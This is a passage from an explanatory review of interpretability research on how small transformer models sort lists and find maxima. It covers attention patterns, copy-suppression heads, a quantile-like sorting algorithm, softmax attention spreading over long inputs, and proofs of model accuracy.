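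The two results are also largely one piece of evidence, because the constant product follows by arithmetic if the total drop stays fixed while the ranges widen in proportion to the gap. Nor does a constant product establish that all the models separate neighbours equally well, since the softmax depends on the actual difference between two scores, while the reported gradient is relative to the size of the matrix entries. A direct test would be to steepen or flatten the scores of a trained model and see which gaps it then sorts best, but Urdshals and Urdshals did not do this.

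### The spread of the gaps and the end state

The mean gap helps set the width of the ranges, but whether a model splits the vocabulary at all depends more on how much the gaps vary. Urdshals and Urdshals built datasets in several ways and recorded which outcome each two-head model reached. The table gives the variance of the gaps for each outcome.

| Lists | Mean gap | One-head sorting | Copy-suppression | Vocabulary-splitting |
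|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, widest lists removed | 2.0–3.3 | 1.6 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.9–6.3 |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 up to a set maximum | 4.0–5.2 | 2.0–6.8 | 7.6–10.5 | 10.8–11.0 |
| Random lists of 4 to 25 numbers | 2.0–10.7 | 1.9–2.3 | none | 2.6–65.2 |

Within each row, more varied gaps lead towards vocabulary-splitting, but no single variance threshold applies to every row. A variance of 3.9 produces splitting when the mean gap is 2.7 and one-head sorting when it is 4.8. Even the mean and variance together don't determine the outcome. Random lists of 22 numbers, with a mean gap of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6, lead to splitting, while filtered lists of ten, with a nearly identical mean (2.4) and variance (2.7), lead to copy-suppression. The length of the lists or the exact shape of the gap distribution must matter too, unless the difference comes from the random starting weights.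 Urdshals and Urdshals did not test systematically for that, and where repeated runs disagreed they listed the most common result.

Their explanation relies on weight decay. When the gaps are uniform, a second head adds little, so the penalty shrinks its weights. A head with small weights can't dominate any range of numbers, but it can still make small adjustments to the other head's output across the whole vocabulary, which produces copy-suppression. If the gaps are more uniform still, even these adjustments help too little to outweigh the penalty, and the head nearly disappears. The sizes of the weights fit this account. The lesser head's weights, relative to the other head's, are largest in splitting models, smaller in copy-suppression models, and smallest in one-head sorting. Urdshals and Urdshals expect the thresholds to move with the strength of weight decay, but they did not vary it.

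The change from splitting to copy-suppression seems to go only one way. The baseline model moved to copy-suppression when it was trained further on the closely packed lists, but training the copy-suppression model further on ordinary random lists did not bring splitting back. The paper points out that a head's ranges can shrink gradually until nothing is left, while there is no equally gradual path in the other direction.

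Similar roles occur outside sorting. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that heads trained on a regression task fall into positive heads, negative heads with the opposite sign, and "dummy" heads whose matrices are close to zero.

The two heads still divide the vocabulary when the baseline model is trained without weight decay, though the matrices are noisier and the division is clear only for numbers below about 20. The model without weight decay reaches the lowest loss of any that Urdshals and Urdshals trained, so the baseline's cleaner division doesn't mean it sorts better.

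Removing layer normalisation has a larger effect. The model still ends up splitting the vocabulary, but its loss keeps falling for about 60,000 steps and it never reaches 100% accuracy. When weight decay is also removed, the model learns to sort much sooner and splits only part of the vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals speculate that, without layer normalisation, weight decay pushes the matrices into simple low-rank patterns before the model has learned to sort.

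### What the suppressing head contributes

The suppressing head, which lowers the logits of the numbers the other head is copying, makes the model more confident in answers that it would have got right anyway. Urdshals and Urdshals replaced each head's output in turn with its average over the dataset. Replacing the suppressing head's output left the accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly and made the predictions less certain, as measured by their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many numbers.

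The negative diagonal alone can't explain the extra confidence. Suppose the copying head gives 80% of its attention to the right number and 20% to the next one, and full attention would add 10 points to a number's logit. The right number then leads by 6 points. A suppressing head that subtracts 2 points for full attention and has the same attention pattern would cut the lead to 4.8. If it instead gave 40% to the right number and 60% to the next one, the lead would grow to 6.4. So the extra confidence has to come from differences between the two attention patterns or from something besides the diagonal, such as other entries of the OV matrix or the normalisation. Urdshals and Urdshals describe the two QK matrices as similar and do not trace the effect further.

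The name of this end state comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of one attention head in layer 10 of the language model GPT-2 Small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head detects this prediction, attends back to the "love" already in the text, and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

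The head in GPT-2 makes the model less confident. McDougall and colleagues found that it raises the entropy of the predictions, while most other heads lower it. Removing its direct contribution takes the model from somewhat overconfident to somewhat underconfident, judged by how often its predictions are correct.

The last result seems inconsistent with their finding that the head reduces overconfidence, since removing such a head should make the model more overconfident. They don't explain the discrepancy.

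In GPT-2, the suppressing head is in a later layer than the copying heads, so its input includes their prediction. If a researcher disables the copying heads, the suppressing head has less to suppress, which partly makes up for the damage. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this "self-repair" on one narrow task to GPT-2's suppressing heads. In the sorting model, both heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head doesn't receive the other's output and can't compensate for its loss in this way.

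Urdshals and Urdshals propose that copy-suppression adjusts a model's confidence to suit its accuracy. GPT-2 often predicts the wrong word, so it benefits from being less certain, while a model that always sorts correctly benefits from being more certain. But because training lowers the loss, almost any component that remains afterwards would tend to shift confidence in the useful direction. The proposal therefore doesn't explain why a head with a negative diagonal does this job. McDougall and colleagues leave the same question open for GPT-2. They suggest that such heads might form to restrain overconfidence or to undo crude copying by earlier layers, but they caution that what a head does after training may not be why it formed.

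## Can a transformer sort without comparing tokens in its attention scores?

Next-larger attention can't sort a list with repeats, such as [3, 5, 5, 8], because it excludes the current number. To sort such a list, a model also has to account for how many copies of that number remain. McDougall, Urdshals and Urdshals, and Gatmiry and colleagues avoid the problem by training their sorting models on distinct numbers. Qi and Zhong also trained models on lists with repeats. The one that sorts them almost perfectly attends to nearly all the listed numbers equally, rather than using next-larger attention, and makes the comparison in its OV matrix.

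### What a model needs to know when numbers repeat

Gatmiry and colleagues point out that a single attention layer without position embeddings cannot sort lists with repeats. Suppose the model is sorting [3, 5, 5, 8] in one run and has written 3, 5, 5. In another run, it is sorting [3, 5, 5, 5, 8] and has written 3, 5. In both runs, the current token is 5 and the context holds two 3s, four 5s, one 8 and one SEP. Without positions, the layer receives only the current token and the number of copies of each token, so it computes the same logits in both runs, even though the next token should be 8 in the first and 5 in the second.

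Position embeddings remove this obstacle, and Qi and Zhong describe a rule that uses them to fix next-larger attention. Let $n$ be the length of the list, $t$ the current token, and $g$ the number of listed elements larger than $t$. Those elements fill the last $g$ places of the sorted list. To fill place $p$, counting from zero, the model should output the next larger number if $g \ge n - p$ and repeat $t$ otherwise. In [3, 5, 5, 8], one element is larger than 5. At place 2, $n - p$ is 2, so the model should repeat the 5. At place 3, $n - p$ is 1, so the model should output 8.

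The repaired rule requires the head to count as well as filter. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) reports that even models with a small hidden dimension can perform optimally at counting, because the softmax separates distinct tokens well enough. But repeats also make filtering harder, because the attention on copies of a number adds up. For a number to get more attention than $m$ copies of a competitor, its score must be higher by more than $\ln m$, as Gatmiry and colleagues note for the task of finding a minimum. With five copies, the gap must exceed about 1.6.

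### Finding the k-th smallest number directly

Qi and Zhong found another method in a model with bidirectional attention, which has no causal mask. The input is a start token (BOS), one to ten digits from 0 to 9, an end token and padding. The model predicts the whole sorted list at once, with the smallest number at the position of the first listed number, the second smallest at the position of the second, and so on.

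This model has no earlier output to start from. At output position $k$, its query token is the number at position $k$ in the unsorted list, which gives little information about the answer. The model must therefore compute the $k$-th smallest element, counting from zero, without first finding the one before it.

For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and a candidate answer $x$, the method computes

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) \;+\; (k + 0.5)\,x$$

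and outputs the $x$ with the highest value. Each listed number contributes a curve that is flat up to $a_i$ and falls by one per step after that. The last term is a straight upward tilt, which becomes steeper for later outputs.

The slope of $f_k$ shows why the peak is in the right place. Each curve has slope 0 to the left of its number and slope −1 to the right, so at any $x$ that isn't itself in the list,

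$$\text{slope of } f_k \text{ at } x = k + 0.5 - (\text{number of listed elements below } x).$$

Let $b_0 \le b_1 \le \dots \le b_{n-1}$ be the sorted list. To the left of $b_k$, at most $k$ elements lie below $x$, so the slope is at least 0.5. To the right of $b_k$, at least the $k+1$ elements $b_0, \dots, b_k$ lie below $x$, so the slope is at most −0.5. The function therefore rises to its only peak at $b_k$ and falls afterwards.

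Qi and Zhong illustrate the method with $a = [3, 10]$ (10 is outside their model's vocabulary, but the arithmetic is the same). For $k = 0$, the slope is 0.5 up to 3, −0.5 between 3 and 10, and −1.5 after that. For $k = 1$, each slope is higher by 1, which moves the peak from 3 to 10.

| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two curves | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −7 | −9 |
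| $f_0(x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

The proof also holds when elements repeat. In [5, 5, 8], the slope falls by two at 5, so both $f_0$ and $f_1$ peak there, and $f_2$ peaks at 8. The extra 0.5 prevents ties, because with a tilt of exactly $k$ the function would be flat between $b_{k-1}$ and $b_k$. Any tilt strictly between $k$ and $k+1$ gives the right answer.

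Statisticians have long found medians and other quantiles in much the same way. To find the number below which a fraction $\tau$ of the data lies, one picks the $x$ that minimises a sum of penalties. An element above $x$ adds $\tau$ times its distance from $x$, and an element below adds $1 - \tau$ times its distance. The total penalty is

$$\sum_i \big[\tau(a_i - x) - \min(0,\, a_i - x)\big].$$

With $\tau = (k + 0.5)/n$, this equals a constant minus $f_k(x)$, so the same $x$ minimises the penalty and maximises $f_k$. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended this kind of minimisation from single samples to linear models.

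### The curves and the tilt in the trained model

Qi and Zhong claim that the network's logits at output position $k$ follow $f_k(0), \dots, f_k(9)$, up to scale and a constant. They support this with plots of the OV matrix and the attention scores.

In the OV matrix, each digit's row is roughly piecewise linear and peaks at the digit itself, with about the same slopes as the other rows. The measured curves have the same shape as the formula's with a multiple of $x$ added, so they rise to their peak, whereas the formula's are flat on the left. Because attention weights add up to 1, adding the same multiple of $x$ to every token's row shifts the logits by the same amount for every list, and a fixed term elsewhere in the model can cancel that shift. The row for BOS rises with $x$, so attention to BOS tilts the logits towards larger numbers.

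For most output positions, the head gives nearly equal attention to all listed digits from 0 to 8, whatever the query token. Adding their OV rows with equal weights produces the sum in $f_k$. The ratio of attention on BOS to attention on those digits grows nearly linearly with the output position $k$, which fits a tilt that rises by the same amount from one output to the next. Qi and Zhong match the line only up to scaling and translation, so the match doesn't establish that the tilt starts at the right height.

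The method needs BOS in the context because softmax attention takes an average, which doesn't show how many numbers went into it. If attention were uniform over the listed numbers alone, [3, 8] and [3, 3, 8, 8] would produce the same average curve, even though the second smallest element is 8 in the first list and 3 in the second. BOS occurs once in every input, so its share of the attention falls as the list grows. The required ratio between attention to BOS and attention to a single number depends on $k$ but not on $n$, so the same scores can work for lists of any length from one to ten.

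The ratio has to be more precise for later outputs. Measured in the slope of a single curve, the tilt has to lie between 1 and 2 for $k = 1$ and between 9 and 10 for $k = 9$. Attention ratios are exponentials of score differences, so the score for BOS can vary over a range of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in the first case but only $\ln(10/9) \approx 0.11$ in the second. (An error has no effect if the neighbouring elements in the sorted list are equal.)

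One exception to this picture is that attention to the digit 9 is generally lower than attention to the other digits. Qi and Zhong think this is likely because $\min(0,\, 9 - x)$ is zero for every possible answer from 0 to 9, so the model can leave out the 9s without changing the sum. They also suggest that attention to 9 and attention to BOS can partly substitute for each other, because the rows for both rise steadily.

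Attention is also uneven at the first output, where the model attends more to smaller numbers, the reverse of the maximum model's method. Qi and Zhong call this a conjecture and check it against the attention pattern for a shuffled list of the ten digits.

Apart from that first output, the attention scores don't rank the listed numbers. The comparison is in the OV matrix, where the entry for a listed number $a$ and a candidate answer $x$ depends on whether $x$ is larger than $a$, so the model doesn't need to compare two positions in the context. The sharp bend in $\min(0,\, a - x)$ raises the rank of this table, much as it does for the one-sided score table in next-larger attention. For $N$ numbers the rank is $N - 1$, so ten digits need a rank of only 9, well within the hidden size of 56.

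### The lists that the bidirectional model got wrong

The bidirectional model reached an average loss of 0.0003 and made no mistakes in the initial tests, which used 4,000 lists of random digits and 4,000 lists from a harder generator. Qi and Zhong also used this generator for training. It fills each list from a smaller set of digits, either a random subset or an unbroken range, so repeats and close neighbours are common.

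They then generated a million more test lists and found two errors:

| Input | Model's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| [9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9] | [0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9] | [0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9] |
| [9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8] | [8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9] | [8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9] |

Each of these lists contains exactly two distinct numbers, and Qi and Zhong expect that more training on such lists would probably remove the errors. The model may also fail on other lists, since a million random draws might not include all 184,755 possible lists (ignoring order).

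The 5 in the first output is unusual because 5 isn't in the list. A head that copies the number it attends to would be unlikely to produce it, but the $f_k$ algorithm makes such an error easy to explain. For this list, $f_1$ rises by only 0.5 per step from 0 to 9, so every number in between has a fairly high value. In the exact algorithm, the value for 9 would still be two units higher than the value for 5, so the trained curves must differ from the formula by more than a rounding error. The second mistake involves a smaller gap, since the value for 8 should be only half a unit higher than the value for 9.

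Both errors occur at $k = 1$, where the tilt has the most room for error, and both lists consist mostly of 9s. Any irregularity in the OV matrix's row for 9 counts seven times in one list and eight times in the other. The rows of the OV matrix therefore seem a more likely source of the errors than the tilt.

### Why the causal model did worse

Qi and Zhong also trained a causal model on the same digits, with repeats allowed. Its task looks easier because the lists always have ten numbers and the model can read the outputs it has already written. It could also ignore those outputs and compute each element directly, so Qi and Zhong regard it as at least as expressive as the bidirectional model. It still did worse, with a loss of 0.015 after about 9,000 batches, fifty times that of the bidirectional model after 5,000. It sorted 98.6% of the random lists and 96.8% of the hard ones.

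The errors occur where the output should change from one number to the next. In one failed test, the list had six 8s and four 9s, and the model wrote seven 8s and three 9s. In another, with five 1s and five 9s, it wrote the 1s correctly but then wrote an 8 before going on to 9. The logit of 9 was also high at that step. Like the bidirectional model's 5, this 8 isn't in the list, and the exact $f_k$ algorithm would have scored it only half a unit below the 9.

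In the QK matrix, attention is fairly equal for query and key tokens from 0 to 4, as the $f_k$ algorithm requires. For tokens from 5 to 9, the matrix shows some of the upper-triangular pattern of next-larger attention. Qi and Zhong think the model combines the $f_k$ algorithm with the repaired form of next-larger attention, though they are "not 100% sure".

They hypothesize that the combination arises because next-larger attention is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. The causal model can read its own last output, so it starts by learning next-larger attention. The bidirectional model can't, so it learns the $f_k$ algorithm from the outset. The changes in the QK matrix during training fit this account. The upper-triangular pattern appears early, and the matrix later shifts towards equal attention, with some success for small query tokens but little for large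 ones.

Causal models aren't inherently limited to this mixture. Qi and Zhong also tried clipping the loss on each prediction at 0.02, to favour good overall performance instead of perfection. Accuracy rose to 99.5% on random lists and 97.1% on hard ones. A model with a hidden size of 300 was already about 99.9% accurate, and they found no errors when they trained it with clipping.

### Fixing the query vector

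In the most direct test of the hypothesis, Qi and Zhong gave the causal model's head the same query vector regardless of the current token. The loss fell to about 0.0003, the level of the bidirectional model, and accuracy reached 100%. The OV rows again showed the piecewise-linear pattern.

With a fixed query, the scores can't depend on both the query and the key, so this model can't use next-larger attention. It still sorts lists with repeats, so even a causal model can sort without comparing tokens in its attention scores.

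The result is weaker evidence about what went wrong in the original causal model. Qi and Zhong say the change makes the model ignore the tokens it has already generated, but the current token still reaches the logits through the direct path, and earlier outputs are still in the context as keys. The test shows that letting the current token direct attention affected the result, as the hypothesis predicts. Qi and Zhong report one loss and one accuracy for the altered model, and don't say how much either varies between training runs.

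The altered model must also produce its tilt differently. In Qi and Zhong's code, the query vector is the same for every token and position, so attention to BOS can't grow relative to attention to the listed numbers as $k$ increases. They note that the separator now plays a role similar to that of BOS, but attention to it can't grow relative to the listed numbers either, for the same reason. The growing part of the tilt could come from the position embedding through the direct path, or from the increasing number of earlier outputs in the context.

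## Do the scores still work for longer lists and other ways of writing numbers?

A model trained to find the maximum scores each number by its size, and the softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all the numbers in the list. Each extra number takes some attention away from the maximum, so scores that work for a list of four numbers may fail for a list of twenty. The model can handle longer lists if its scores rise more steeply with size.

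### How steep the scores have to be

The score slope $\beta$ is the average rise in score when the key token increases by one. Suppose that the rise is exactly $\beta$ at every step, and that a list of $n$ numbers has a single maximum with score $s$. The worst case is a list in which all $n-1$ rivals are one step lower, with scores of $s-\beta$, because any smaller number would score lower still. The maximum then receives a share of

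$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+(n-1)\,e^{s-\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\beta}}.$$

This share is more than one half only if $\beta > \ln(n-1)$. If the OV matrix copies both numbers equally strongly and nothing else affects their logits, the model gives the wrong answer whenever the share is below one half. The measured slope in the max-of-4 model of Gross and colleagues is 1.236.

| List length | Slope needed for more than half | Worst-case share at slope 1.236 |
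|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2.94 | 0.15 |

The slope is just steep enough for four numbers. The other rows are hypothetical, because a model trained on lists of four has no embedding for a fifth position. A model trained on longer lists could learn steeper scores. Gross and colleagues also prove accuracy bounds for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers.

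Random lists are much easier than the worst case. With a slope of 1.236, one copy of the maximum gets 3.4 times the attention of one copy of the number below it, so the model fails only if the list has at least four copies of that lower number and a single copy of the maximum. In lists of 20 numbers drawn at random from 0 to 63, this happens about once in 5,000 lists.

If all the numbers are distinct, the list length hardly matters. In the worst case, the other numbers are the ones just below the maximum, and their scores are $\beta$, $2\beta$, $3\beta$ and so on below its score. Their weights then form a geometric series, so the maximum always gets more than $1-e^{-\beta}$, or 71%, of the attention. The figure is about the same for very long random lists, where all 64 numbers occur about equally often. The copies of 63 together get about 71% of the attention, although each copy gets very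 little.

### Why attention spreads out as inputs grow

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this limit. Suppose that the highest and lowest scores a head can give differ by at most $D$. The weight on any one of $n$ items then lies between

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-D} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}e^{D},$$

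so it must fall towards zero as the list grows. They also showed that such a bound $D$ exists for every attention head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, however many layers it has. To show that this causes errors, they used the worst case above, with one maximum and $n-1$ copies of a lower token.

The theorem limits the attention on each single position, so the total attention on many copies of the maximum could still be high. Its bound can also be very loose. If the scores rose by 1.236 at every step from 0 to 63, $D$ would be about 78, and the bound would exceed 1 for any list shorter than about $10^{33}$. The worst-case formula predicts problems at $n=5$ because it uses the difference between the scores of two neighbouring numbers rather than the whole range of scores.

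In language models, the range can be small enough for the theorem to apply at ordinary lengths. Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found that the range $D$ averaged 5.69 across its heads. A head with that range can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. No such limit applies at this length to the head with the largest range, 14.78.

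They also trained a small model to find a maximum. Each item had a priority drawn at random between 0 and 1 and a label from one of ten classes, and the model had to output the label of the item with the highest priority. It used a single attention head with MLPs before and after it, and trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. Its accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, fell steadily on larger sets:

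| Items | 16 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 98.6% | 97.1% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 97.1% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Priorities almost never repeat in this task, but they get closer together as the list grows. The average distance between the two highest is about 1/17 for 16 items and 1/1,025 for 1,024 items, so the same slope produces a much smaller difference in score. Attention on an item with nearly the highest priority also does more harm here than in max-of-K with distinct numbers, because that item's label is unrelated to the correct one.

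The second row shows the remedy from Veličković and colleagues, who divide all scores by a temperature below 1 to make the slope steeper. They choose the temperature from the entropy of the attention weights, using a curve fitted to inputs on which the maximum did not get the highest score. They don't give all the attention to the top-scoring item because, on such inputs, that would lose the right answer completely. The gains are small, at most about four percentage points, and they call the method ad hoc. It helped more when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with it on thirty algorithmic tasks, improving results on nearly all of them. The exceptions included bubble sort and heapsort.

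### Scores that grow with the list

The worst-case formula suggests a more systematic remedy, since the required slope grows like $\ln n$. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies the scores by $s\ln n$, where the model learns $s$. In the worst case, each rival's weight relative to the maximum changes from $e^{-\beta}$ to $n^{-s\beta}$, and the maximum's share becomes

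$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-s\beta}}.$$

If $s\beta$ is 1, the share stays just above one half at any length. If $s\beta$ is larger, the share approaches 1 as the list grows. This is consistent with the theorem because the range of the scores now grows with the list. Nakanishi reports that language models with this change learned faster and retrieved information better from long contexts. Models that were given the change during or after pretraining gained part of the benefit.

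The idea has since spread to other kinds of model. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables, calls the problem "attention fading" and also uses temperature scaling. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in very long contexts to the spreading of attention. It examines length-aware scaling and a simpler method, keeping only a shortlist of documents before applying the softmax.

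Another option is to replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If $k$ tokens score high and the rest score far enough below them, each of the $k$ keeps a weight of about $1/k$, however many other tokens there are.

But $\ln n$ isn't the right factor for every set of scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count how many keys score within a distance $t$ of the highest score, including the highest itself. Calling this number $N(t)$, they define

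$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

and prove that, for long contexts, attention stays spread out if the factor multiplying the scores is far below $\Lambda$ and concentrates on one key if it is far above. In the worst-case list, all rivals are at distance $\beta$, so $\Lambda = \ln n/\beta$, which grows with the list. For consecutive distinct numbers, the maximum is at the first rival, where $\Lambda = \ln 2/\beta$ for every list length. This agrees with the constant 71% above. (Ties for the highest score need separate treatment.)

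The factor's growth rate also differed in their experiments on language models. For Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training context, the best factor grew roughly like $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster. In a smaller GPT model that learned the factor during training, it grew more like $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

### Longer lists in sorting models

For a sorting model, longer lists mean smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted order. Gatmiry and colleagues took models trained on lists of 16 numbers and tested them on every length up to the full vocabulary. The single-stage models failed on longer lists, while the two-stage models, which need both attention layers, sorted them almost perfectly.

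In the two-stage models, the first layer mainly handles small gaps and the second handles larger ones. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most of these models still predicted the next number correctly if the gap was one. At average gaps, the second layer attends most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer helps the second by giving it an upper limit on the next number. The second layer would then need to rank correctly only the few numbers between the current number and that limit, which is easier than ranking the whole list. To test this, they set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to a chosen larger number. The second layer's most-attended key usually lay between the two, rising with the chosen number and levelling off near 300. However, this pattern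 did not hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, and in the longest lists the next number would be that close. The upper limit therefore probably helps most at intermediate lengths, while the longest lists depend more on how well the first layer handles small gaps.

A second stage doesn't always help. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to find a minimum, the single-stage models did better on longer lists. The researchers attribute this to the two layers dividing the computation differently.

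### A guarantee for approximate sorting

*In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, 2026) proves that a transformer with softmax attention and fixed weights can approximately sort lists of any length. The proof uses an idea from an earlier preprint, *Provable optimal transport with transformers* (Daneshmand, 2024), which treats sorting as a matching problem. Given numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and increasing targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$, we match each number with a different target to minimize the sum of squared distances. The best matching pairs the smallest number with the smallest target, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, which sorts the list.

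The transformer solves a softened version, in which a number can be shared among several targets. The weight between number $i$ and target $j$ has the form

$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-(x_i-y_j)^2+u_i+v_j}{\lambda}-1\right),$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ makes the match sharper. This is the exponential of a score, as in attention, and the squared distance is a two-sided score like the one that failed for next-larger attention. Here the corrections $u_i$ and $v_j$ make it work. They have to give every row and every column of $P$ the same total, so that each number and each target is used equally. Each layer takes one step towards the right corrections, with one head updating the $u_i$ and another the $v_j$.

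The conditions in the preprint are demanding:

- Daneshmand sets the weights by hand, and the proof doesn't show that training would find them.
- The input holds the numbers as real values, not as tokens whose order the model must learn. It also contains the targets, some precomputed statistics and empty columns in which the model stores $u$ and $v$.
- The bound on the error is proportional to $n^{3/2}/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$, so a list twice as long needs eight times as many layers for the same bound. The bound also holds only above a minimum depth, which grows with $n^3$ and rises steeply as $\lambda$ shrinks.

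The proof also chooses a step size that depends on $n$ and is part of the weights, so it is less clear that the guarantee holds for a single set of weights at every length. In a demonstration, however, the same weights handled lists of four and eight numbers. After 2,000 layers, the input [0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.0] gave [0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73].

Training can find a much shallower solution. Daneshmand trained a 20-layer model on lists of seven numbers, and its attention patterns also approximated the correct matching well for lists of eight and nine. These lists contained evenly spaced numbers in random order, so they didn't test close neighbours or large gaps.

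### Sorting by swapping neighbours

A model can also sort a list by repeatedly choosing two neighbouring elements to swap, instead of writing out the answer. Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers. After each swap, the model received a reward of 1 if the list was sorted and a penalty of 0.001 if it wasn't. The lists contained the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8 in random order.

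In the successful models, the attention from the last position tends to increase with the number it attends to. Maximum models rank numbers in a similar way, but these models use the whole order. They usually choose the swap with the largest difference in attention between the two neighbours. A head can pass on this difference if each position raises the logit for swapping with its right neighbour and lowers the logit for swapping with its left. The logit for swapping positions $i$ and $i+1$ then depends on $a_i - a_{i+1}$, which is positive when the larger number comes first. In this design, the later layers compare the numbers using the ranking in the scores.

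Neither pattern is exact. Bhalla and colleagues measured the share of number pairs that the attention weights put in the right order. Chance would give 50%. The share rose with the embedding dimension (the hidden size) and levelled off at about 30. It reached 87% for lists of six, which leaves about two of the 15 pairs wrong, and 78% for the accurate models on lists of eight. The accurate models chose the swap with the largest difference 76–77% of the time and one of the top two more than 90% of the time.

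Accuracy levelled off much earlier, at a dimension of about 6 for the models trained longest on lists of six. Beyond that, larger models formed a clearer ranking but did not sort better. Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that a larger hidden size improves a model's internal representation of the task in a way that accuracy alone wouldn't reveal. But they did not change the attention weights to see whether the swaps changed, so the evidence that the models use the ranking is correlational.

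Longer lists were also harder to learn. Among models with a dimension above 16, 99.2% of those for lists of six chose a correct swap for every possible ordering, compared with 37.4% of those for lists of eight. Bhalla and colleagues explain some failures of small models by a "local greedy trap", in which the model swaps the most obviously wrong neighbours and neglects the overall order. This explanation is puzzling because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list one step closer to being sorted.

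### Numbers written as two digits

So far, each number has had its own token or value. If a model receives 38 as a 3 and an 8, its score has to combine the two digits. Suppose the score is $aT + bU$, where $T$ is the tens digit and $U$ is the units digit. For 40 to score higher than 39, we need

$$4a > 3a + 9b, \quad\text{or}\quad a > 9b.$$

Each step in the tens digit must therefore add more to the score than the difference between the highest and lowest units scores. With $a=5$ and $b=1$, for example, 39 would wrongly score higher than 40 (24 against 20). The same condition applies if the scores don't rise in straight lines.

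To give 40 the same lead over 39 that 39 has over 38, $a$ must be $10b$. The scores for 0 to 99 then span $99b$, compared with $9b$ for single digits. At a slope of 1.236, these ranges are about 122 and 11. Veličković and colleagues show that the size of a head's query and key weights limits the range of its scores, so keeping this slope over two digits may require much larger weights.

Information about both digits also has to be at the same position before a head can add their scores. The token for the 8 in 38 contains no information about the 3. If a one-layer model found the largest tens digit and the largest units digit separately, it would answer 78 for the list [38, 71]. With two layers, the first could copy each tens digit to the position of its units digit, and the second could score the whole number. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time could instead find the largest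 tens digit first, then compare units only among the numbers that share it. It wouldn't need the large weight on the tens, but the second comparison would have to depend on the query.

The two-layer model in Bau Lab's April 2026 puzzle has to solve this problem, and it is 100% accurate. The one-layer model, which handles single digits, is also 100% accurate. Submissions closed on 30 April, but the puzzle page gives no solution, and there seems to be no published solution with a named author for either model. How the two-layer model combines its digits is still an open question.

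*April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)*, an unsigned and undated web page, partially analyzes the one-layer model. One of the model's four heads gives about 99% of its attention to occurrences of the largest digit, averaged over 10,000 sampled lists. In every sampled list, the digit this head attended to most was the largest. The other three heads give most of their attention to marker tokens. The page doesn't yet include the OV matrix, so it hasn't shown that the head copies the digit it attends to. Its example lists have five digits, so there are only 100,000 possible lists, and a computer could easily check them all.

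## How was the account of the maximum model turned into a proof of its accuracy?

In the max-of-4 models, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Plots of the weights support this account, but they don't show how often the model is right. Each model trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Gross and colleagues used the account to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible lists without running the model on each one.

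Gross and colleagues chose proof partly to test the explanation. In a companion post, they describe proof as a way to make sure that an explanation corresponds to the model, and the proof's length as a measure of how much the explanation compresses the model. Someone who knows nothing about a model has to try every input to establish its accuracy, but understanding the model should let them skip most inputs.

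### The theorem and its two parts

Let $f(\mathbf t)$ be 1 if the model gives its highest logit to the maximum of the list $\mathbf t$, and 0 otherwise. The theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf t)\big] = \frac{1}{64^4}\sum_{\mathbf t} f(\mathbf t) \;\ge\; b.$$

The left side is the model's expected accuracy on a uniformly random list, and $b$ is the accuracy bound. The same form works for other input distributions and performance measures, but Gross and colleagues use accuracy on uniformly random lists throughout.

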